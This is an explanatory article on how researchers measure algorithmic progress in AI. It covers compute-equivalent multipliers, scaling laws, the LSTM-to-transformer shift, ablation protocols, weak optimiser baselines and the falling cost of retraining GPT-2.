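# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI: efficiency multipliers and capabilities that earlier designs lacked

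## What is measured, and the ideas the measurement needs

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement that comes from better methods of building and training models rather than from using more computation. Researchers usually express it as a multiplier, which is how many times less computation a new design needs to reach the same result as an older one. For example, a design that needs a tenth of the computation has a multiplier of 10. Researchers can then compare very different inventions on one scale, and forecasters can multiply progress in methods by growth in available computation. Using a multiplier assumes that the older design could have reached the same result with enough computation.

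The change from the LSTM to the transformer casts doubt on that assumption. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was a standard design for processing text until *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which nearly all large language models have used since. The paper reports tests on translation, scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. From English to German, the smaller transformer scored 27.3 after 3.3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations of training. GNMT, Google's LSTM-based translation system, had scored 24.6 with seven times as many operations, and an ensemble of GNMT models had scored 26.3 with about fifty-five times as many. By this comparison, the transformer gave the same result, or a better one, for far less compute. But the saving depends on the task. From English to French, the smaller transformer scored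 38.1, below GNMT's 39.9, and only the larger transformer scored higher than GNMT, with about a sixth of its compute.

The same event can also be described as transformers doing things that an LSTM would not have done. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained both designs on the same text with the same context length (the stretch of text a model can draw on at once). The LSTMs predicted text near the start of a passage as well as transformers of equal size, but fell behind further in. The LSTMs seem to have lacked the ability to use distant context, but the experiment compared models of equal size over a limited range of sizes, so it doesn't show whether a much larger LSTM could close the gap.

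### Why the difference matters

AI forecasters often use "effective compute", a model's training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods behind it. A lab with ten times another's compute and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. According to Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, if efficiency grows fast, artificial general intelligence could arrive much sooner, competitors could catch up shortly after a breakthrough, and a novice could soon afford a model able to help them develop a bioweapon.

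All three inferences hold only if the multiplier applies to the actor in question. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the largest gains of the past decade grew with compute, so big developers benefited far more than small ones. On this account, limits on computing power would also slow algorithmic progress, because the gains appear only at large scale.

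A regulator faces a similar problem when a rule applies to every model trained with more than a fixed number of operations. If better methods only reduce the computation needed for known abilities, the regulator can lower the threshold at roughly the same pace. But if a new design brings an ability that older models lacked at any size, a model well below the threshold might do what no model above it had done before, and the regulator could not anticipate that by lowering the threshold on a schedule.

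### Training compute

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts example text well. Training compute is the count of arithmetic operations this takes, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a transformer with N parameters that trains on D tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6·N·D

Kaplan and colleagues count six operations per parameter for each training token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

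The short formula leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the context length. By Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, the omitted part is about 5% of the rest in a model 1,600 numbers wide that reads 1,024 tokens at a time, so the short formula is safe to use for passages of that length. At a hundred times that length, the omitted part would be about five times the rest, and the short formula would greatly underestimate the total.

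### Loss and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9. The next-token loss is the average over a large body of text that the model did not train on, and it is the usual measure of quality in this field. A model that assigned equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

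Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. At 2.9 nats, the perplexity is about 18.

The loss depends on how text is split into tokens, so losses from models with different vocabularies aren't directly comparable. It is also an average, so it blends early tokens in a passage with late ones. Kaplan and colleagues found the LSTM's weakness by examining the loss at separate positions.

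### Scaling laws

Loss falls as training compute rises, and it does so regularly enough that a simple curve fits:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any amount of compute because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably predict which name a novelist will choose next. The rest of the loss, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The coefficient A sets its level, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. A plot of L − E against C with both axes on logarithmic scales is a straight line with slope −α.

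Exponents for language models are small. With α = 0.1, close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for a small modern transformer, ten times the compute removes about 21% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about a thousand times the compute. A modest improvement in loss can therefore translate into a large multiplier, and a small error in measuring loss can cause a large error in the multiplier.

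If a new design has a constant multiplier, so that each operation is worth k old ones, C becomes k·C in the formula and the line shifts sideways without changing its slope. An old design that lacks an ability, such as using distant context, might instead level off at a loss above E that no amount of compute could reduce. If the new design got below that loss, the compute-equivalent gain (how many times more training compute the old design needs to match the new one) would have no finite value.

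*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such a curve as a local empirical model, not a theorem, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. The curve's floor, E, is also uncertain because nobody observes it directly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got about 1.8. For a model with a loss of 2.5, this difference lowers the reducible part from 0.81 to 0.70.

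### Splitting a budget between parameters and data

A fixed compute budget can pay for a large model that sees little text or for a small model that sees a lot. Training is compute-optimal when the split gives the lowest loss for the money. To find it, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and, in one of their three methods, fitted a law with separate terms for parameters and tokens:

L = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q

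The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training. Since C ≈ 6·N·D, a fixed compute budget allows more parameters only with fewer training tokens. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best split, p·P/N^p = q·Q/D^q. At that point, a small percentage shift between parameters and tokens does not lower the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the two exponents are nearly equal in practice, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. The common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

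For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the size of the earlier models, many of which had under 100 million parameters, and partly to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the steps a model takes as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

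The test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of the 280 billion in an earlier model, Gopher, and trained on more than four times as many tokens. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks with the same compute budget and no new kind of layer.

Developers often depart from this optimum on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run after training. Anyone comparing two designs needs to know how each one split its compute between parameters and training tokens, because the effect of a poor split may be mistaken for a flaw in the design.

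### How the designs work

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each token to the next. At every step it computes a new state from the old state and the current token. Small learned functions called gates control this update. A forget gate scales down parts of the old memory, an input gate controls how much new information is added, and an output gate sets how much of the memory passes to the rest of the network. The state is the same size after ten thousand tokens as after ten. *Poolformer* (2025) describes recurrent networks, which include the LSTM, as having only the current token and a compressed past. If a text opens with a telephone number and the LSTM has to repeat it five thousand tokens later, it can do so only if every update in between has preserved the digits.

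Self-attention, the central operation of the transformer, keeps earlier tokens separately available. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It then rescales these scores, turns them into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In the telephone example, a query that matches the keys of the number's tokens retrieves the digits in one step, however far back they are. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) points out that this direct route also helps training, because the signal that corrects the parameters need not travel back through every intermediate state. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, while an LSTM's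 computation grows in proportion to the length. Vaswani and colleagues calculate that an attention layer still needs less computation than an LSTM layer as long as the number of tokens is smaller than the model's width.

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the transformer's feed-forward block, which processes each token after attention. In an ordinary transformer, this block is two large matrix multiplications with a simple function between them, and every token uses all of the block's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and sends the token to one or a few. The model can therefore hold many more parameters than it uses on any one token, and the N in the compute formula should count only the parameters in use. Hoffmann and colleagues mention a mixture-of-experts model with 1.7 trillion parameters. They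 also cite evidence from Clark and colleagues that the benefit of this design shrinks as models grow, but caution that those experiments held the number of training tokens fixed and so may understate the benefit.

### What "algorithmic" includes

When a newer model beats an older one, any of four things may have improved. Architecture is the structure of the network, such as whether it uses attention or a recurrent state. The training recipe includes the method for updating parameters, the learning-rate schedule, and the split between parameters and tokens. Data is the training text, which can vary in quantity and in how well it is filtered. Hardware is the chips, and it is closely related to the low-level software that runs a given calculation efficiently on them.

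A FLOP count is a poor measure of hardware gains. FlashAttention, a way of organising the attention calculation on a chip, saves time and energy but leaves the number of operations unchanged, so it gets no multiplier. The distinction between hardware gains and architectural gains is also blurred. An LSTM has to process a passage in order, while a transformer can train on all its positions in parallel. This shortens training but hardly changes the FLOP count, though it probably did much to make very large training runs practical.

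The larger confusion is over whether to count data. In their 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used 231 published models to measure how fast the compute needed for a given performance fell. Such a figure can include gains from better data as well as better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" for architecture and recipe together, and they hold the dataset constant in their experiments. Beren Millidge, whose argument is relayed in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, considers "algorithmic progress" a misleading term for whatever remains after accounting for compute. Ho now prefers "software progress", which explicitly includes data. Some published rates also measure a different quantity. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, similar figures can refer to the cost of training in one case and the cost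 of running a finished model in another.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of better models and better data by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative public model recipe, including its architecture, and a representative public text dataset. They then trained small models on combinations of these recipes and datasets. Because loss on different datasets is not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data accounted for a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes for a factor of 3.7. They expect clean data to matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They also doubt that the 3.7 reflects the full purpose of the model work, because much of it kept training stable and affordable at sizes where the older recipes would have broken down.

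## Choosing the yardstick: what is held equal and what counts as cost

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare improvements that developers add after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Each improvement had raised a different score on a different test, so they converted every gain into training compute. If a model with the improvement used training compute C, and a model without it would need an estimated C′ to perform equally well, the gain is C′/C. Both models should be compute-optimal.

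Gundlach and colleagues apply the same idea to whole designs and write the gain as a function f(C) of compute C. The old design with compute C performs as well as the new design with compute C/f(C).

Suppose the old design reaches a loss of 3.0 with 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one reaches it with 2 × 10¹⁹. Then f(10²⁰) = 5. Davidson and colleagues' ratio is also 5, but their C is the compute of the improved model, so they would report this gain at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The difference matters only if the gain changes with scale, in which case "a gain of 5 at 10²⁰ FLOP" is ambiguous unless the author says which design used 10²⁰ FLOP.

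The function f is the CEG function, and its value at one point, such as f(10²⁰) = 5, is a multiplier. Most published gains are multipliers. A forecaster who applies one to a training run a thousand times larger assumes that f is constant over that range, but a single measurement is no evidence that it is.

If the old design levels off above the target loss, f has no value there, and people loosely call the gain infinite. An experimenter can't observe this directly, because every experiment ends at some finite amount of compute. If the largest run of the old design used 10²¹ FLOP and still missed the target, while the new design needed 2 × 10¹⁹, the experiment shows only that the gain is above 50, perhaps 60, or that it doesn't exist because the old design never reaches the target.

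### The target

When loss is the target, the multiplier can depend on which loss is chosen. Gundlach and colleagues compared an LSTM with a modern transformer and found, from the same fitted curves, that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3 nats but 29 times as much to reach 4.4. If two designs differed by a constant factor, the multiplier would be the same at every threshold, so a multiplier that changes with the threshold is a sign that the gain depends on scale.

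The weakest model in a comparison limits which loss threshold can be used. For their tests of single components, Gundlach and colleagues used a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant reached. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, which is very poor compared with any model that people use. Adding another weak variant can raise the threshold further.

Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about, but they are harder to convert into compute. Davidson and colleagues give an example from mathematics. Training a checking model on human judgements of each step in a solution, rather than only on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times the pre-training compute had scored 20 points higher. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the slope estimated from only two data points, the 8-point gain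 is worth 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

The same kind of straight line gave much stranger results elsewhere. Fine-tuning one model on carefully cleaned scientific text appeared to give a 1,700-fold gain on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only a 5-fold gain on GSM8k, a set of school word problems. Davidson and colleagues regard some of their estimates as implausibly high and suspect that the straight line is the cause. Where they could, they relied on a direct comparison, which doesn't need the line but gives only a bound. On MATH, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary one trained with 67 times the compute, so the gain was more than 67-fold.

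### The cost

FLOP is the usual unit of cost because anyone who knows a model's size and number of training tokens can estimate it, and because it doesn't depend on the chip. But developers pay for machine hours, and the machines need enough memory to hold the model.

FlashAttention saves time without changing the FLOP count, so the two measures of cost can give quite different results. A plain implementation of attention writes the full table of scores to the chip's main memory and reads it back, and the arithmetic units often sit idle while the data moves. FlashAttention avoids most of that traffic by working through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that this makes some training setups 3 times faster, and others less. One commenter on the essay thinks the factor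 of 3 applies to the attention step alone. If so, and if attention took 30% of the training time, the whole run would be only 20% shorter.

What FlashAttention improves is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. Utilisation connects FLOP to money:

cost = C / (u·R)

C is the training compute, u is the utilisation, and R is the number of operations a dollar of rental would buy at peak speed. A better design or better data can lower C, better systems software raises u, and better or cheaper chips raise R. The FLOP-based multiplier measures only changes in C.

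Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a team that runs at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from raising it. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay lists utilisation figures for large training runs, including 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022 and about 40% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. These figures show no strong trend, but larger clusters lose more time to communication between chips, and much of the engineers' work went into keeping utilisation from falling.

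Memory is harder to account for, because a model that doesn't fit on the available machines can't be trained on them at any speed. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, raise this problem for mixture-of-experts models. The FLOP count covers only the parameters in use, but the developer has to store all of them and move data quickly between the machines that hold them. A small lab might therefore be unable to use a design even if it needs very few FLOP.

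Mixing units can also produce errors. Sanderson and colleagues define the gain as a ratio of FLOP, but they estimate some gains from training times. For sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, they cite a model that matched another with more than twice as many parameters. The larger model took 1.33 units of time per training step and the sparse model took 0.55, a ratio of 2.4. They double this ratio to account for the difference in size and get 4.8. But the larger model takes longer per step largely because of its size, so this calculation seems to count size twice.

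### Whose compute

A gain measured in training compute also leaves out what others have spent or will spend later. Davidson and colleagues discuss Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers fine-tuned on detailed answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tasks, and Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about tenfold, which excludes the cost of training GPT-4. The method saves compute for a developer who can get the answers cheaply, but it can't improve the largest existing models because it needs a better model as the teacher.

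Some improvements save computation in training but require more when the model is used. In another of their cases, a model writes 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model picks the most promising one. This improves results as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold would, and training the second model adds only about 0.05% to the training compute. But answering a question takes about 200 times as much computation. That increase matters little to someone who wants to know whether a model can solve a problem at all, but it matters a great deal to a company that answers millions of questions a day.

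### Retraining GPT-2

GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, is a good test of these distinctions because people keep retraining it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the original cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, his own training program, nanochat, matched GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 a year. By mid-March, the training time was down to 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, an automated summary of the project's code.

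Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* uses a benchmark score as the target and measures cost in money. He counts a run as matching GPT-2 when it reaches 0.2565 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. He credits the fall in cost to better chips, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

Byrnes offers a rough split:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
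|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Learning algorithm, such as architecture and optimiser | 5 |
| Systems software | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The hardware factor has some support, since Epoch AI estimates that operations per dollar grow by about 30% a year, which compounds to a factor of 6 over seven years. The rest is a guess, as Byrnes acknowledges. He thinks data accounts for a large share because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat is trained on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational text that suits tests of knowledge. He chose the four factors so that they would multiply to 600, and many other sets of four would fit equally well.

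If the split is about right, the same event can be described in three very different ways. The cost of training a GPT-2 fell 600-fold. The compute needed to train one fell about 40-fold, through better algorithms and data together. The learning algorithm became 5 times as efficient, a gain of only about 26% a year.

Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, does a similar calculation for Karpathy's earlier retraining of GPT-2, in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, that run took 24 hours at $28 an hour, while the original had reportedly cost $256 an hour. The two machines differed in speed as well as price, so the ninefold drop in the hourly price doesn't measure the contribution of hardware. Gundlach compares peak operations per dollar and gets a factor of about 10. He attributes another factor of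 3 to using fewer FLOP, because Karpathy had better data and didn't repeat the same text many times. This leaves a factor of about 2.25 for systems software and higher utilisation (2.5 if the original cost $50,000, 2.1 if it cost $43,000).

That agrees well with Byrnes's 2.5 for systems, but the agreement is weak evidence. Gundlach warns that prices and the amount of training could easily be off by a factor of four. OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 read its training text. Gundlach assumes ten and notes that a figure such as twenty would push the leftover below 1, meaning that software had become less efficient since 2019. The hardware factor also looks too high. For the H100 he uses a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which for 16-bit arithmetic applies only when half the weights are zero in a particular pattern. Ordinary training can reach at most about half that speed.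 Correcting this would cut the hardware factor to between 5 and 6 and roughly double the leftover.

The FLOP side of Byrnes's split is easier to check. If GPT-2 read 100 billion tokens, as Gundlach assumes, the formula 6·N·D gives about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in 3.04 hours, which is 26 times fewer. If GPT-2 made twice as many passes over its training text, the ratio would be about 50. Byrnes's 40 lies between the two, so it is at least a reasonable guess for algorithms and data together, though the calculation can't show how much each contributed.

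### Counting the same gain twice

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a much faster overall rate, which he guesses is a factor of about 4 a year. He describes progress in terms of "compute multipliers". An idea with a multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10.

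Byrnes finds this hard to believe. A fourfold gain every year for seven years compounds to a factor of about 16,000, and even after a generous discount, he reads Amodei as claiming at least 3,000. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have contributed less than a factor of 10, excluding the transformer itself and the correction of its scaling recipe. Data and longer context windows add an amount he can't quantify, and there are limits to how much systems work can add. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains as algorithmic that other people already count as hardware gains.

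One of his examples concerns utilisation. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips running at 60% utilisation. It buys another 10,000, and the extra communication cuts utilisation to 40%. Its engineers then find a way to restore 60%, so the company now performs twice as many operations per second as before. An analyst who records a doubling of compute for the chips and a further factor of 1.5 for the engineers' work will report a threefold gain. This is an error because it measures the chips at their peak speed and then also credits the repair. In a consistent count, adding the new chips raised operations per second by a factor of 1.33, since utilisation fell to 40%, and the repair raised them by a factor of 1.5, which together make 2.

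The other example is a new chip that can do arithmetic faster with less precise numbers. Researchers adapt the training method to tolerate the lower precision, and training becomes 1.3 times cheaper. Anyone who counts this gain as algorithmic progress and also multiplies by the improvement in the chip's peak operations per dollar has counted it twice.

Amodei's figure is easier to defend as a rate at which the total cost falls. He defines a multiplier in dollars and says that new hardware has the same effect as a better algorithm. Before giving his guess of 4, he mentions his team's older estimate of 1.68 times a year and points out that it leaves out hardware and the efficiency of running models on it. Later in the essay he calls the 4 a decrease in the "cost curve" and gives 2023 and 2024 as examples, so he may not mean that it held in 2018. On this reading he counts nothing twice, but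 a reader who multiplied his 4 by growth in FLOP or by falling hardware prices would count hardware gains twice. A rate in dollars should instead be multiplied by growth in spending. If a company spends three times as much and costs fall by a factor of four, its effective compute grows twelvefold, with the better chips already included.

Even so, the disagreement remains. If hardware improves by 30% a year, a total of 4 a year leaves a factor of about 3.1 for everything else. Byrnes puts the core learning algorithm at about 1.3 a year, and Gundlach gets about 1.6 from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Much of the difference would have to come from data, from methods that companies keep secret, or from methods that pay off only at large scale. Amodei can see such methods when outsiders can't, which is a reason to take his guess seriously,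 but he offers no calculation for it. His most concrete evidence is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, cost customers about a tenth as much. However, the price of using a model can fall without training becoming any cheaper.

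## Measuring one change: ablations and matched training runs

The multiplier for a single change, such as a new way of encoding word order, is the simplest to measure. An experimenter trains two models that differ only in that change and compares the compute each needs to reach the same loss. The test is called an ablation when the experimenter starts from a modern design and replaces one part with its older version.

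### The protocol

1. Fix the training text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the held-out text used for evaluation. A change in any of them changes the loss.
2. Tune the learning rate separately for each model. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step, and two designs rarely share the same best value.
3. Train both models with the same budget.
4. Pick a loss that both reach and find the compute at which each one reaches it. The ratio is the gain.
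5. Repeat the runs with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the text, and report the spread.

Tuning the learning rate takes many extra runs. For their larger experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at eight learning rates, each about 1.8 times the last. They fitted a parabola to the final losses and chose the rate at its lowest point. To save compute, they used only 5% of the usual number of tokens for each trial, assuming that the best rate for a short run also suits a long one.

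The crossing point is hard to find from unfinished runs. Partway through training, a model has a higher loss than one that has finished training on the same amount of data, because the learning rate is still high. The same effect distorted Kaplan and colleagues' results. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the loss curves of two training methods can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so they compared only finished runs. They trained the reference method on several amounts of data D, fitted the curve L = a·D^(−b) + c to the final losses L, and solved for the amount of data at which the reference method would match the new method's final loss.

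Seeds matter because a small error in loss becomes a larger error in compute. For the scaling law in the first section, the relation is roughly

ΔC/C ≈ ΔL / (α·(L − E))

Gundlach and colleagues use an exponent of 0.093 and an irreducible loss of 1.9. With those values, an error of 0.01 nats in the loss shifts the multiplier by about 3% at a loss of 5.3 and about 8% at a loss of 3.3.

### Putting old parts back into a small transformer

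Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Each run used about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP by the short formula, several hundred million times less than Chinchilla's. They tried at least three learning rates for each variant and compared the variants at a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
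| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| Rotary positions | Sinusoidal positions | 1.44 |
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67 |
| Best of three learning-rate schedules | Worst of the three | under 1.05 |

The activation is the simple function inside the feed-forward block. GeLU acts on each number separately, while SwiGLU uses one set of numbers to scale another. Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed wave pattern to each token to mark its position. Rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so their match depends on the distance between two tokens. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size, and RMSNorm is a simpler version that does not subtract the mean. An optimiser is the rule that turns an error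 signal into a change in the parameters. SGD uses one step size for all parameters, while AdamW adjusts the step for each parameter according to its recent history.

Gundlach and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds. A 5% difference in compute corresponds to only about 0.015 nats of loss here, so chance could easily create or hide the differences between schedules. But the 1.87× gain corresponds to about 0.2 nats, which is too large to dismiss as noise.

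It could also be too high because only the learning rate was retuned, so each older part had to work with settings that suit the modern model. Normalising after each block is generally considered less stable, and some of the 1.87 may come from using settings that don't suit it. The gain of 1.67 over SGD also depends on how much effort goes into making SGD work. Gundlach and colleagues measured it with batches of 64 passages and with momentum and weight decay set to values recommended for SGD. They found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD training with batches above 128, and they cite work by Srećković and colleagues in which the right settings leave only a very small gap between SGD and Adam, the method on which AdamW is based.

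### Adding new parts to a small GPT-2

Sanderson and colleagues instead started from a plain version of GPT-2 and added one improvement at a time, using models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every model for 50,000 steps and calculated each gain as 50,000 divided by the number of steps the improved model needed to reach the plain model's final loss. They had also estimated each gain from published results.

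| Change | Estimate from publications | Measured, 50 million | Measured, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positions | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention shares one set of keys and values among a layer's parallel attention operations, mainly to save memory when the model generates text. In these measurements, both multi-query attention and sparse attention made training less efficient at the smaller size and had roughly no effect on efficiency at the larger one.

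The published results behind the estimates were not matched comparisons. For rotary positions, Sanderson and colleagues used the ratio of sizes between BERT, which has 110 million parameters, and a newer model with 65 million that performed about as well after the same number of steps. Their estimate for layer normalisation comes from an LSTM that needed 60% of the usual steps. Both estimates still fall between the two measured values, but the estimate for sparse attention, which brings savings mostly on very long texts, is several times too high for models of this size.

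The FlashAttention runs give an indication of the noise in these measurements. FlashAttention's true gain is 1, because it leaves the FLOP count unchanged, but the smaller model showed a gain of 1.06 from a loss difference of 0.005 nats. At the larger size, the final loss with FlashAttention was 0.010 nats lower than without it. Sanderson and colleagues report no repeated runs, so gains of a few per cent in this table are weak evidence of a real improvement.

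The larger model's results are also inconsistent. With sparse attention it reached a loss of 3.418, well below the plain model's 3.542. By the stated method, it must have reached the target within 50,000 steps, so the gain should be at least 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem, with a loss of 3.535 and a gain of 0.93. Either the losses or the gains must be wrong, and the claim that these two changes are merely neutral at the larger size depends on which. Readers can easily check for this kind of error by comparing the final losses with the multipliers.

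When a variant never reached the target loss, Sanderson and colleagues compared the two models at the lowest loss the variant did reach. This always produces a finite multiplier, even for a design whose loss has levelled off and would never reach the original target. An experimenter who wants to know whether a multiplier exists at all should report that the variant missed the target.

### Weak baselines

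The most common way to get an inflated multiplier is to tune the new method carefully and leave the old one on default settings. Optimisers are the best-documented case, because researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, often claiming to halve the cost of training. AdamW changes each parameter w by

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

Here m is a running average of the parameter's gradient (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error), v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The experimenter has to choose the learning rate η and the weight decay λ, which pulls parameters towards zero.

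Wen and colleagues found that several papers reporting large gains had compared their methods with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0006, taken from the recipe for GPT-3. For a model with about 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. In one example from their search, the best rate for a model with 130 million parameters was 0.008, about 13 times higher. A new optimiser with no real advantage could therefore have shown a twofold gain over the untuned baseline.

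They then tested AdamW and ten rivals, tuning each with equal care. At several model sizes and amounts of data, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeated the process until no change did. Sophia, Muon and MARS had each been claimed to give a twofold speedup, but no rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, treat each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting each number separately. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and models trained with Muon scored no better than AdamW's on an average of ten benchmarks.

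Even 1.1 may be an overestimate, because Wen and colleagues count tokens rather than FLOP. They cite evidence that a good implementation keeps the extra computation per step below 10%, but an overhead near that limit would cancel most of the gain.

*The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports a nearly twofold speedup from giving different parts of the network different learning rates. The speedup held for models from 0.12 to 1.1 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues did not re-test this claim, but they list the method among those that used the GPT-3 recipe as a baseline. Because a badly tuned baseline can be slow at every size, consistency across sizes is weak evidence for the speedup.

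Sophia's developers did tune AdamW's learning rate. But according to Wen and colleagues, the developers' program did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than normal. With properly shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters. Tuning both optimisers equally could not have revealed the problem, because both were tested on the same poorly shuffled text.

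Giving both methods identical settings isn't fair either. Lion, an optimiser that uses less memory, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a paper on optimisers for language models, recommends comparable tuning budgets and lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should cover, from the learning rate and batch size to numerical precision. Few ablations come close to this, and the ones in Gundlach and colleagues' table cover one of the nine groups.

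Old designs are also hard to compare fairly because their published training recipes were made for other conditions. Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on a strong recipe that Melis and colleagues published in 2017. It includes dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. On a large sample of web text, where memorising is not a problem, a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. On their fitted curve for LSTMs, closing that gap would take roughly eight times the compute. Keeping the recommended dropout would therefore have multiplied the transformer's apparent advantage by about eight, and a longer search might find other settings that hold the LSTM back.

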